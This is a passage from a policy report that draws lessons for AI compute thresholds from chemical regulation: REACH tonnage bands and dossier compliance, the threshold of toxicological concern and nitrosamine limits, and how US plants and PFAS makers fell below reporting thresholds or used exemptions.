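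In the table, known CMR substances are four times as common among those that some firm also makes in larger amounts. This could reflect greater hazard, but firms also test those substances more. Screening for reproductive effects begins at ten tonnes, and below that level the only standard test for genetic damage uses bacteria. A reproductive toxicant made at 5 tonnes a year could easily have no CMR classification because nobody has tested it for reproductive effects. The 1.5% is therefore a minimum, and how far the true figure exceeds it is unknown.

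Another gap is that firms making less than ten tonnes of a substance need not assess whether it is persistent, accumulates in living things and is toxic. For its cost estimates, the European Commission assumed that screening would flag 2.7% of substances for investigation and that about a fifth of those would prove to have all three properties. At these rates, about 155 of the 5,744 substances registered only in the lowest band would be flagged, and about 31 would have all three properties.

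Closing the CMR gap looked fairly cheap. The Commission estimated that assessments for all 294 CMR substances in the band would cost just under €5 million, or about €17,000 per substance. Spread over the 3,952 business users who would have to contribute information, the cost is €1,261 each. The Commission expected users to save money because each was already spending an estimated €1,500 to €3,500 on its own assessment. However, users at the low end of that range would save money only if the new reports replaced at least 84% of the work they now do themselves.

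The same data weaken the common argument that volume thresholds spare small firms. Of the 929 companies that had registered these CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes, 82% were large and only 9% were small or very small. A large company can make or import many substances in small amounts. High compute thresholds may protect small AI developers better, but a lower threshold for one data domain would also apply to large developers that train small specialized models.

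The UK government reached a more cautious view in *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023). It counted 262 CMR substances registered or notified at 1 to 10 tonnes in Great Britain, 56 of them only in that band, and estimated that assessing all 262 would cost £3.7 million. These figures do not independently confirm the EU's, because many of the registrations had carried over from the EU system. The review did not put a value on the health benefits because it had no data linking the missing assessments to illnesses they might have prevented. It proposed no change while a wider reform of registration was under way. Both reviews show that the ten-tonne threshold misses hazardous substances, but neither measures the resulting harm.

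### Did firms supply the data?

A threshold can work only if firms above it do what the law requires. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tested this for substances made or imported at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. On behalf of the German Environment Agency, they examined 2,053 dossiers that firms had submitted by March 2017. They checked eight kinds of safety data: toxicity from repeated doses, genetic damage, harm to unborn young, harm to reproduction, toxicity to wildlife, accumulation in living things, and two kinds of breakdown in the environment.

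The reviewers first checked whether each dossier contained the standard test or a valid reason for not needing it. Many firms had instead argued for using other evidence, which REACH allows, so the reviewers examined those arguments more closely in 500 randomly chosen dossiers.

| What the reviewers judged | Compliant | Non-compliant | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, after the first step (2,053 dossiers) | 24% | 8% | 67% |
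| All data, after every step (500 dossiers) | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| Arguments from data on a similar substance | 61% | 17% | 21% |
| Arguments combining several weaker sources | 28% | 24% | 48% |

These figures are averages across kinds of data, and the rates for each kind differ widely. For toxicity to wildlife, 46% of entries were non-compliant, so at least 46% of dossiers had at least one serious gap. Reproductive toxicity had the lowest rate of non-compliance, at 9%, but only because reviewers could not settle 76% of the cases, and they found just 14% clearly compliant.

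If every unsettled entry turned out to be inadequate, non-compliance would average 55% instead of 24%. It could be even higher, because some entries that passed might fail a full review. The reviewers mostly checked whether an argument met the formal requirements and did not judge its scientific quality. But some of the unsettled entries may contain good studies that did not follow a standard method.

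A firm can comply without running the test. In the first step, only 12% of entries contained an accepted standard test, while 57% relied on a substitute or a reason for leaving the test out. Lawmakers partly intended this, to limit animal testing. But someone has to read a firm's argument to know whether it is sound, so the data is much harder to check than the tonnage.

ECHA checks incoming dossiers only for completeness. After tightening that check in June 2016, it initially rejected about 0.5% of submissions, far below the 24% of entries that the German reviewers judged non-compliant.

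### Checks on suspect dossiers

ECHA later examines the content of some dossiers in compliance checks. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of all dossiers. In 2025 it carried out 214 checks and adopted 208 decisions, through which it can order a firm to supply missing data. The yearly number is small compared with the total partly because one check can cover many firms that registered the same substance with shared data.

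It is tempting to divide 208 by 214 and conclude that 97% of dossiers fail. One problem is that the two numbers need not refer to the same dossiers, since a decision often comes the year after the check began. A more important one is that ECHA deliberately picks dossiers it suspects of having gaps. Let f be the share of all dossiers that are inadequate, a the chance that ECHA checks an inadequate one, and b the chance that it checks a sound one. The failure rate among checked dossiers is then

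f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Suppose that 240 of 1,000 dossiers are inadequate, and that ECHA checks 30% of these but only 3% of the sound ones. It checks 72 inadequate dossiers and about 23 sound ones, so about 76% of its checks find a problem although only 24% of all dossiers have one. As ECHA gets better at picking out inadequate dossiers, the share of its checks that find a problem will rise, even if dossiers overall are no worse. If it selected dossiers at random, a would equal b and the formula would give f, the share of all dossiers that are inadequate. This is why the German review is a better guide to dossiers as a whole, although its data are almost ten years old and its criteria differ from ECHA's.

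In a 2025 enforcement project, inspectors found that one in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures had no registration. Inspectors tend to visit importers they have reason to suspect, so the rate among all imports could be much lower. Still, the project found a failure that dossier reviews cannot detect, because these importers had not submitted a dossier.

Mixtures also make volume harder to measure. A company that imports 20 tonnes a year of a cleaning product containing 10% of a particular solvent is importing 2 tonnes of that solvent and would normally have to register it. If the company does not know the recipe, it cannot calculate the solvent's tonnage. A developer that buys a mixed dataset could have similar trouble working out how much of its training compute it used on biological sequences.

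### Separating the proxy from its enforcement

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. The substances in the German review had all crossed the 100-tonne threshold, so firms already had a duty to supply data on them. Moving the threshold would not have improved the dossiers, but more checks, or checks before registration, might have. For the 74 unassessed CMR substances, changing the threshold could help but more checks would not, because the law does not require a safety assessment for them.

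The failures also reinforce each other. If a firm above the threshold submits a weak study of reproductive toxicity, regulators may not classify the substance as hazardous, and firms making smaller amounts will then escape the stricter rules for known hazards.

The exposure studies only partly support domain-specific thresholds for AI. They show that the quantity of a chemical predicts exposure much better when combined with a rough category. But the categories that helped most described how a chemical reaches people. For an AI model, that corresponds more closely to who can use it and for what than to the data it was trained on.

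## How does the threshold of toxicological concern sort chemicals by class, and where does it fail?

Under the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), the limits for untested chemicals range from 0.15 micrograms a day for those that may damage DNA to 1,800 micrograms a day for those with the most harmless structures. Newer data broadly support the limits for the lowest and highest of the three main classes. The limit for the middle class is based on too few tested chemicals, software often assigns chemicals to different classes than experts do, and the method does not work for some very potent groups.

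The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) addresses how toxic a chemical is, which is hard to judge from production volume, the proxy in the previous two sections. An assessor still needs a separate estimate of how much of the chemical people take in. The method is meant for substances that people consume in tiny amounts and that nobody has had reason to test, such as impurities, breakdown products and minor flavorings. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021) reports that by 2010 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had used the TTC to evaluate more than 2,000 of the roughly 2,500 flavorings on the EU market. Another 400 needed more experimental data.

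An earlier US rule set a single limit for every chemical. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that a substance migrating from food packaging needed no toxicity tests if it made up less than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. For someone who eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day, that is 1.5 micrograms a day. The FDA set the limit this low because an untested chemical might cause cancer. The later class limit for chemicals with simple, well-understood structures is 1,200 times higher.

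### Sorting by structure

The three chemical classes come from a decision tree of 33 questions that Cramer, Ford and Hall published in 1978, before the limits were set. Most of the questions are about chemical structure, such as whether a molecule contains a particular ring or any element outside a short list. A few are about whether the substance occurs naturally in the body or is a common component of food.

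Class I contains simple molecules that the body breaks down efficiently, such as propylene glycol and mannitol. Class III contains structures that give no strong reason to presume safety, or that suggest toxicity, such as chlorobenzene and acetonitrile. Class II contains those in between, such as beta-carotene and the flavoring maltol. Cramer and colleagues checked the scheme against 81 chemicals with known toxicity. The classes overlapped, but Class I chemicals were generally the least toxic and Class III the most.

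### From animal studies to 90 micrograms

In *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels* (1996), Munro, Ford and colleagues turned these classes into numerical limits. They collected animal studies of 613 organic chemicals, including pesticides, drugs, food ingredients and industrial chemicals. From each study they took the no-effect dose, the highest dose at which the animals showed no effect. They normally accepted a study only if a higher dose had caused an effect, which showed that the study could detect harm.

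The studies yielded 2,941 no-effect doses. For each chemical, the team kept only the lowest, which came from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If the study lasted only part of an animal's life, they divided the dose by three to estimate what a lifelong study would have found. They then sorted the chemicals by Cramer class and found the 5th percentile of the no-effect doses in each class. Only one chemical in twenty has a no-effect dose below that level.

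To estimate the percentile, they fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the doses follow a bell curve:

5th percentile = e^(μ − 1.645σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the no-effect doses. For Class III, the result was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Multiplying by 60 kilograms, the assumed weight of an adult, gives 9 milligrams a day. Dividing by 100, the usual safety factor when toxicologists apply animal results to people, gives 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms (µg), a day.

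| Cramer class | Chemicals | Median no-effect dose (mg/kg a day) | 5th percentile (mg/kg a day) | Limit per person (µg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 137 | 116 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| II | 28 | 26 | 0.91 | 540 |
| III | 448 | 9 | 0.15 | 90 |

The classes differ clearly on average, but chemicals within a class differ just as much. The median Class III chemical is 13 times as toxic as the median Class I chemical. Within Class III, the table's figures imply that a chemical one standard deviation from the median is about 12 times more or less toxic than the median. If someone picked one chemical at random from each of these two classes, the Class I chemical would be more toxic about one time in five. The method handles this overlap by basing each class's limit on its most toxic chemicals, which makes the limit needlessly strict for most of the others.

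### The chemicals below the 5th percentile

By design, about 5% of the chemicals in each class have a no-effect dose below the one used to set the limit. In Class III, 24 of the 448 chemicals did. Their no-effect doses were still between 3 and 90 times the limit of 90 micrograms a day, so taking in that amount of one of them would not necessarily harm people, but the safety margin would be less than the usual hundredfold. All 24 were pesticides, drugs or industrial chemicals, and none was a food additive or common food ingredient.

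Munro and colleagues considered using the 1st percentile instead. That would have lowered the Class III limit from 90 to 20 micrograms and left only 8 chemicals below the percentile, with margins of 15 to 90. They judged the gain too small, partly because they had already chosen the lowest no-effect dose for every chemical. The stricter limit would have protected 16 more chemicals in the dataset, but every untested Class III chemical would have had a limit less than a quarter as high. A regulator choosing a compute threshold must also weigh missed cases against false alarms, but Munro and colleagues could count the chemicals each option would miss.

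The original data also contain a few chemicals whose structure made them look safer than they were. Kroes, Renwick and colleagues (2004), in *Structure-based thresholds of toxicological concern (TTC)*, found three Class I chemicals with no-effect doses below the 5th percentile for Class II. One of these doses was also below the 5th percentile for Class III, which put it at less than five times the Class I limit.

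### Lower limits for nerve poisons and DNA damage

Some chemicals are dangerous at doses well below the Class III limit. Kroes and colleagues, an expert group convened by the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, examined whether nerve poisons, chemicals that cause birth defects and several other kinds needed their own limits. Most did not, because their no-effect doses were similar to those already in the three classes. Organophosphates, which include many insecticides designed to attack the nervous system, were an exception. The 5th percentile of their no-effect doses was about a tenth of that for other nerve poisons, and the usual calculation gave a limit of 18 micrograms a day. EFSA later extended this limit to carbamates, another group that includes insecticides.

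Chemicals that damage DNA required a different calculation, because toxicologists generally assume that even a very small dose of one carries some risk of cancer. Kroes and colleagues used data on 730 carcinogens. For each, they started from the daily dose that gives tumors to half the animals, called the TD50, and assumed that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls. A risk of one in a million is 500,000 times smaller than a risk of one in two, so

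dose at a one-in-a-million risk = TD50 / 500,000

A carcinogen with a TD50 of 1.25 milligrams per kilogram therefore reaches that risk at 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram, or 0.15 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult. The group set this as the daily limit for any chemical with a structural alert, a molecular feature associated with DNA damage. The straight line probably overstates the risk because it doesn't account for the body's ability to repair DNA.

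### The cohort of concern

Some carcinogens would pose more than a one-in-a-million risk even at an intake of 0.15 micrograms. The table shows how many chemicals in selected groups would do so.

| Structural group | Tested carcinogens | Above a one-in-a-million risk at 0.15 µg a day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aflatoxin-like compounds | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Azoxy compounds | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| N-nitroso compounds | 105 | 47 | 45% |
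| Steroids | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Certain dioxins and furans | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Hydrazines | 57 | 2 | 4% |
| Aromatic amines | 162 | 5 | 3% |

Kroes and colleagues called the first five groups the "cohort of concern" and did not apply the 0.15-microgram limit to them. Steroids and dioxins were in the cohort for a somewhat different reason from the rest. They do not cause cancer by damaging DNA directly, so the straight-line calculation does not suit them. Dioxins also stay in the human body far longer than in rats, and the hundredfold safety factor is too small to cover the difference.

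EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) gives the current European list of exclusions. The list includes aflatoxin-like, azoxy and N-nitroso compounds, benzidines, steroids, and substances likely to build up in the body. It also includes substances that the underlying datasets do not represent: inorganic chemicals, metals, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and organosilicons. EFSA added organosilicons because Munro's dataset contained none. It removed hydrazines from the earlier list because only 2 of the 57 in the table exceeded the accepted risk.

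The method does not cover allergies either. It excludes proteins, which include the most potent food allergens, and Kroes and colleagues found too little evidence on how allergic reactions depend on dose to set a limit for smaller molecules.

### EFSA's decision tree

An assessor following the 2019 guidance first searches for toxicity data on the chemical or a closely related one. If the data are good enough for an ordinary risk assessment, the assessor must use them instead of the class limit. The assessor also may not use the TTC if EU food or feed law requires toxicity data on the substance, so the maker of a new food additive cannot cite a low intake to avoid testing. Finally, before applying the TTC, the assessor checks the list of exclusions.

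The assessor then estimates the intake of people who consume the most and works from the strictest limit to the most lenient:

1. If there are signs that the chemical could damage DNA, the limit is 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day.
2. If there are none, but it is an organophosphate or carbamate, the limit is 0.3.
3. Otherwise the limit depends on the Cramer class: 1.5 for Class III, 9 for Class II and 30 for Class I.

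These are the limits per person divided by 60 kilograms. If the intake is below 0.0025, the lowest limit, the assessor can stop without sorting the chemical. Harm is unlikely when the intake is below the relevant limit, and the chemical has low priority for further work. An intake above the limit means only that the assessor needs another method, usually an assessment of that particular chemical.

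Suppose a laboratory finds an unfamiliar contaminant in bread, and the people who eat the most bread take in 0.5 micrograms of it per kilogram of body weight a day. Whether that intake exceeds the threshold of toxicological concern depends on the chemical's class.

| What the assessor knows | Limit (µg/kg a day) | Result at 0.5 µg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| It is an N-nitroso compound | None | Excluded; needs its own assessment |
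| It may damage DNA | 0.0025 | 200 times the limit; needs its own assessment |
| It is an organophosphate | 0.3 | Above the limit; needs its own assessment |
| It is in Class III | 1.5 | A third of the limit; harm unlikely |
| It is in Class I | 30 | A sixtieth of the limit; harm unlikely |

Now suppose that the contaminant is in Class III and a sound animal study gives a no-effect dose of 0.03 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 100 gives a safe intake of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram, which the heaviest consumers exceed. The assessor would have passed this chemical under the class limit, but flags it because data come first. Under the same rule, a Class III chemical with a no-effect dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram would be acceptable at more than 300 times its class limit.

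EFSA treats the unidentified components of a mixture as if they damage DNA, provided chemists can show that none is on the list of exclusions. The assessor adds up the unknown components and applies the limit for DNA damage to the total. If there is evidence that nothing in the mixture damages DNA and that it contains no organophosphates or carbamates, the assessor can use the Class III limit, which is 600 times higher. This gives anyone who wants the higher limit a reason to find out what the mixture contains.

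European practice is less uniform than the tree suggests. Serafimova and colleagues note that regulators judge some untested pesticide breakdown products in groundwater against the old limit of 1.5 micrograms per person a day. If the same substance is found in food and belongs to Class III, its limit is 90 micrograms. They also consider estimating intake one of the biggest practical difficulties, because a person may take in the same chemical from several sources, or several chemicals that do the same kind of damage.

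### Testing the limits on newer data

Munro's dataset is 30 years old, and toxicologists have since repeated the calculation on other datasets. In *Thresholds of Toxicological Concern for Cosmetics-Related Substances*, Yang, Barlow and colleagues (2017) assembled data on 552 chemicals found in cosmetics, corrected errors in Munro's dataset and combined the two. Serafimova and colleagues report a test on 329 chemicals from EFSA's database. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update for carcinogens that do not damage DNA, gives a Class III threshold of 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 120 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult.

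| Dataset | Chemicals | Class I (µg a day) | Class II (µg a day) | Class III (µg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munro, original | 613 | 1,800 | 540 | 90 |
| Munro, corrected by Yang and colleagues | 606 | 2,900 | 640 | 90 |
| Cosmetics | 552 | 2,500 | Not set | 470 |
| Munro and cosmetics combined | 963 | 2,700 | 370 | 140 |
| EFSA's food chemicals | 329 | 1,000 | Not set | 87 |

The Class III limit looks safe, since only one of the new estimates is lower, and by just 3%. The Class I limit looks slightly less secure. Serafimova and colleagues, who work at EFSA and Austria's food safety agency, conclude that the food data confirm the limits are protective, but their Class I estimate of 1,000 micrograms is well below the official 1,800. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 187 to 2,190, so the data are consistent with the official limit but also with one several times lower.

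The results also depend on which chemicals researchers include. Class III chemicals in cosmetics give a limit five times higher than Munro's, probably because manufacturers choose low-toxicity ingredients for products people put on their skin. A regulator using the cosmetics limit for pesticides would be too lenient.

None of the 552 cosmetics chemicals had a no-effect dose below its class limit. The lowest no-effect dose, 125 micrograms per kilogram for the flavoring allyl heptanoate, is about four times the Class I limit, which is the highest of the class limits. Like Munro's 24 chemicals, those that were more toxic than expected for their class had a smaller safety margin but still had one.

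### The weak middle class

The two most toxic chemicals in the cosmetics data, allyl heptanoate and the coloring canthaxanthin, have the lowest and second-lowest no-effect doses, yet both are in Class II, which is supposed to be of intermediate concern. Because Class II has only 40 chemicals, these two were enough to pull its 5th percentile below that of Class III.

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Classes II and III in the cosmetics data or the combined set. In Munro's original data, they found a significant difference only when they left out the division by three for shorter studies, a step the published limits include. They declined to propose a Class II limit for cosmetics.

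EFSA has changed its position on Class II. In 2012 its scientific committee recommended treating Class II chemicals as Class III because there were so few of them. A joint workshop with the World Health Organization in 2014 recommended keeping Class II for the time being, and the 2019 guidance does so, with the original limit of 540 micrograms. EFSA's guidance on pesticide breakdown products applies the Class III limit to both classes. The data better support this more cautious approach, since the combined dataset gives a Class II limit about a third below the official one. But the choice matters fairly little, because few chemicals belong to Class II and the hundredfold safety factor still applies.

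### Disagreements over a chemical's class

Wrongly putting a Class III chemical in Class I raises its permitted intake twentyfold. Firman, Boobis and colleagues (2024) did the largest check of these classifications in *Evaluating the consistency of judgments*. They compared the classes that expert groups and two free programs, Toxtree and the OECD QSAR Toolbox, assigned to more than 3,000 chemicals, mostly used in food.

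| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| US flavor industry experts and EFSA | 97% |
| US flavor industry experts and the UN's expert committee on food additives | 99.8% |
| Toxtree and the OECD QSAR Toolbox | 83% |
| Food safety experts and software | About 70% |

EFSA's 97% is better evidence that trained people can apply the rules consistently than the near-perfect agreement in the second row, because the UN committee had typically taken its classes from the industry experts. The rate for the two programs matches an earlier comparison by Bhatia, Schultz and colleagues (2015), who found that software tools disagreed on 16% of 1,016 fragrance materials.

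Some of the disagreement between experts and software comes from questions that call for judgment. To decide whether a chemical is a common component of food, experts draw on what they know about diets, while Toxtree checks a list of 104 substances, only 23 of which ever reach that question. As a result, experts put isothiocyanates, which they appear to regard as ordinary parts of the diet, in Class II, while Toxtree puts them in Class III. This kind of error makes the assessment more cautious and mainly causes unnecessary work.

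Programming faults can be more dangerous. One of the 33 questions separates simple benzene compounds from more complex ones, and Firman and colleagues found that Toxtree answered "No" for every chemical that reached that question. As a result, the program put 1,4-benzenediamine and many similar compounds in Class I, understating their hazard. Firman and colleagues could identify the fault this precisely only because Cramer and colleagues had published the questions.

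Other errors come from the rules themselves. Toxtree's *Cramer rules with extensions* adds five questions to catch chemicals that the original tree puts in Class I or II even though their no-effect doses are low. The FDA has developed an Expanded Decision Tree with six classes, each with its own limit.

### Nitrosamines in medicines

Excluding a group from the TTC leaves regulators with no default limit for its untested members. This became a serious problem in July 2018, when regulators began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, because some batches contained NDMA, a nitrosamine. Nitrosamines are among the N-nitroso compounds in the cohort of concern. Manufacturers and regulators soon found them in other medicines, including the heartburn drug ranitidine.

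International guidance on medicines normally allows up to 1,500 nanograms a day of an untested impurity that may damage DNA. This is ten times EFSA's limit for food, because the guidance accepts a cancer risk of one in 100,000, while EFSA's limit assumes one in a million. But the guidance excludes the cohort of concern, which includes nitrosamines such as NDMA. Regulators had enough animal data on NDMA to set a limit of 96 nanograms a day. Many of the other nitrosamines had no cancer studies, so European regulators applied a strict default of 18 nanograms a day to them.

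That default treated every untested nitrosamine as if it were among the most potent. Kroes and colleagues had already published data in 2004 showing how much the group varies. Of the 105 tested nitrosamines, 47 exceeded a one-in-a-million risk at 0.15 micrograms a day, while 3 were still below that risk at 15 micrograms a day, so the strongest and weakest differ in potency by at least a hundredfold. The default was hardest to meet for nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself, because a manufacturer cannot simply remove their source.

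In 2023 European and US regulators adopted a scheme that divides nitrosamines into five categories by predicted potency. Most nitrosamines damage DNA only after an enzyme attacks a carbon atom next to the nitrosamine group, and the attack requires a hydrogen atom on that carbon. An assessor counts the hydrogens on the two neighboring carbons, converts the count into a score, and adjusts the score for other parts of the molecule that make the attack easier or harder. Chemicals with higher scores are predicted to be less potent and are given higher limits.

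| Category | Predicted potency | EU limit (nanograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest | 18 |
| 2 | High | 100 |
| 3 | Medium | 400 |
| 4 | Low | 1,500 |
| 5 | Lowest | 1,500 |

The US limit for category 1 is slightly higher, at 26.5 nanograms. Nitrosamines in categories 4 and 5 get the same limit as any other impurity that may damage DNA, so the exclusion has in effect ended for them. As in EFSA's tree, adequate data on a particular nitrosamine take precedence over its category.

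The scheme replaced one broad label with several narrower ones, which was possible because chemists understood how nitrosamines cause damage and had cancer studies on many of them. It is less certain for the large, drug-like nitrosamines that prompted it, because most of the nitrosamines tested are small molecules. If these larger molecules are more potent than the score predicts, a medicine could contain up to 83 times the old default without exceeding its limit.

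### What the class limits required

The TTC depends first on a large number of tested chemicals. The few most toxic members of a class set its 5th percentile. These are about 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III, but only one or two of the 28 in Class II. This is why the Class III limit has barely moved when researchers corrected the data, while the Class II limit remains in dispute. Even a hundred cases per class would leave only five below the 5th percentile, and no group of AI models has close to a hundred comparable tests of harm.

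The sorting rule also had to divide the chemicals usefully. When Munro and colleagues applied the FDA's structural categories to the same 613 chemicals, one fell into the lowest category, 15 into the middle and 597 into the top, so the scheme would have worked almost like a single threshold. The Cramer tree did better. It had been in print for 18 years, so Munro and colleagues could not have adjusted its questions to improve their results.

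The exclusions kept the other limits usable. Judging by the European default for medicines, a single limit strict enough to cover untested nitrosamines as well as other chemicals that may damage DNA would have been around 18 nanograms a day, compared with EFSA's limit of 150 for food. Hundreds of less potent chemicals would then have faced a limit about eight times stricter because of one group that chemists can recognize by its structure.

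## How do firms respond to thresholds, and what loopholes open?

Many chemical plants drop below reporting thresholds while still using the chemical, and chemical firms have made heavy use of exemptions for small quantities. In Massachusetts, up to 40% of an apparent fall in toxic releases during the 1990s may have come from plants that no longer had to report. There is no documented case of an AI developer similarly avoiding a compute threshold, but the AI rules have similar gaps. The widest is in the US rules for models trained "primarily" on biological data, because a developer can move a model out of that category without making it less capable.

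A firm can avoid the duties attached to a threshold in three ways. It can actually reduce the quantity being counted, by using less of a solvent or training a smaller model. It can lower the count without changing the activity, for example by dividing production between two subsidiaries. Or it can use an exemption as written. Lawmakers usually welcome a real reduction. The other two responses, even when legal, are gaming if they remove the duty but leave the risk in place.

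These responses can look alike from outside. A plant that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds a year has made a real reduction of about a tenth. If the reporting threshold is 10,000 pounds, the cut also removes all of the plant's emissions of that solvent from the public record.

### Plants that stopped reporting

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much this distorts the record. The federal Toxics Release Inventory doesn't record why a facility stops reporting a chemical. Under a 1989 Massachusetts law, plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the form has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting. Most plants covered by the law must report every listed chemical they use in amounts above 10,000 pounds a year.

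An earlier version of the study, printed in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), covers 23,200 reports that 1,092 plants filed from 1990 to 1999. In 3,758 cases a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next, and in 1,271 of those it answered the optional question about why. In 66% of the answers, the plant said that it still used the chemical in an amount below the threshold. In only 19%, it said that it had replaced the chemical, eliminated it or not used it that year.

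Bennear fitted a statistical model to the answers she had and used it to classify the cases without answers. Plants that had been close to the threshold, or had released little, were the most likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical. The model classified 72% of the unanswered cases as drops of this kind. She then estimated the missing releases under three assumptions, for only the chemicals and industries that the law had covered from the start. Total releases in the table include waste that plants sent elsewhere.

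| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Share of reported fall that is artificial | Fall in on-site releases, 1991–1999 | Share of reported fall that is artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Shrinking at the average rate for reporting plants | 36% | 33% | 65% | 9% |
| Unchanged forever | 31% | 43% | 38% | 47% |

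The 2008 article puts the worst case at up to 40%. That figure assumes that plants kept releasing as much each year as when they last reported, and it depends on modeled estimates for plants that gave no reason. Counting only plants that said they had dropped below the threshold, the 2004 version puts the maximum at 15% for total releases and 17% for on-site releases. Releases fell under every assumption, so the threshold distorted only the size of the improvement.

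Comparisons between plants were distorted more, because a plant can look clean simply by having stopped reporting several of its chemicals. When Bennear sorted plants into four equal groups by their releases, up to 45% were in the wrong group. In the worst case, two-thirds of the plants in the cleanest group belonged in a dirtier one, while a quarter of those in the dirtiest group belonged in a cleaner one.

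The study does not establish why plants dropped below the threshold. Chemical use rises and falls with business, and a plant just above a threshold is the most likely to slip under it by accident. In 287 cases, a plant that had dropped below the threshold later started reporting the same chemical again, which looks more like fluctuation than planning. Research on company accounts has found profits clustered just above zero when managers' pay depends on making a profit. A similar cluster of plants just below 10,000 pounds would be good evidence of deliberate avoidance, but plants do not report use below that level, so nobody can look for it in these data.

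Plants in Massachusetts also release much less on average than plants elsewhere, so the estimates may not apply nationally. A change in the federal threshold for lead gives some national evidence. When EPA lowered it to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds. Facilities that had not reported lead the year before made up about three-quarters of the new total but accounted for only about 8% of the releases, so the old threshold had missed little of the lead.

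### PFAS in mixtures

An exemption can also cause a threshold to fail. The 100-pound threshold that Congress set for PFAS, a group of durable synthetic chemicals, initially applied to 172 of them. EPA received only 89 reports in the first year, which came from 38 facilities and covered 43 of the chemicals. It received 87 in the second year.

One likely reason was an exemption for small concentrations. If a listed chemical in a purchased mixture was below a set concentration, the facility could ignore it when checking the threshold and calculating releases. With a 1% cutoff, a factory using 50,000 pounds of a coating that contains 0.9% of one PFAS would count none of it, even though the 450 pounds it handled would be more than four times the threshold.

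EPA had ended this exemption for other persistent chemicals in 1999, when it first lowered their thresholds. It reasoned that even minimal releases could do significant harm, and that small concentrations could add up to more than the new thresholds. Congress did not put PFAS on the list of chemicals of special concern, so the exemption still applied to them. EPA ended it for PFAS with a rule in October 2023, starting with reports for 2024. The rule also stopped facilities from using a short form that omits releases, and required suppliers to tell customers about even small concentrations of any chemical of special concern.

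EPA expected between 623 and 2,015 additional reports a year, each costing about $5,300 in the first year. It is unclear whether EPA received them. Reporting was already rising in 2023, the last year of the exemption, when EPA received 168 forms from 61 facilities. EPA released preliminary data for 2024 without a summary or trend analysis. The early numbers may also have been low because US industry hardly uses some of the listed chemicals.

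Facilities could still avoid reporting by using several similar PFAS in small amounts. A facility that handled 80 pounds of each of three PFAS would be below the threshold for each, despite handling 240 pounds in all. EPA's *Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances to the Toxics Release Inventory*, proposed in October 2024, would address this by creating 15 categories covering more than 100 PFAS and counting everything in a category toward a single 100-pound threshold. It was still a proposal in November 2025.

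EPA has moved the other way in a separate rule that requires a one-time report on PFAS made or imported in past years. In November 2025 it proposed to exempt concentrations below 0.1%, whatever the total volume. According to JD Supra, EPA's reason is that firms are unlikely to have records of lower concentrations, because labeling rules at the time did not require them. An April 2026 action changed only the timetable and left the exemption to a later final rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*. EPA's argument is reasonable and could apply equally to AI developers asked about datasets they assembled years ago.

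### The exemption for small volumes

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a firm must notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, so that EPA can review the risks. A firm planning to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which EPA aims to review in 30 days. For decades, the firm could start production if EPA had not decided within those 30 days.

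The exemption is useful because it lets a company lawfully supply small amounts of a new compound to customers while EPA reviews a full notice for larger volumes, as one supporter explains in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. A critic in the same article replies that a chemical made in small amounts can still be risky. That objection is strongest for chemicals that persist and accumulate, such as PFAS. EPA (2021) counted about 600 PFAS with low-volume exemptions in July 2021, none of which had gone through the full review. If each had a single producer operating at the limit, the total would have been 6,000 tonnes a year. Actual output was probably far lower, but exemptions granted one chemical at a time don't limit the total.

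EPA first asked companies to give up these exemptions voluntarily. Its invitation (EPA, 2021) cited a 2016 effort that had led companies to withdraw more than half of 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS. But eleven months after the broader appeal, companies had withdrawn less than 3% of the exemptions, according to EDF, an environmental campaign group, which blamed the lack of any consequence for refusing.

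EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) then changed the rule for new applications. EPA had reviewed eight applications for PFAS since April 2021 and found them all ineligible, either because of the risks or because the review was too complex to finish in 30 days. Since January 17, 2025, EPA has had to deny any PFAS application on receipt, without a substantive review. The rule defines PFAS by chemical structure, and it also makes substances ineligible if they are expected to break down into PFAS or contain them as impurities. Applicants for any chemical must now wait for EPA's approval before starting production. The ban does not cancel exemptions that companies already hold.

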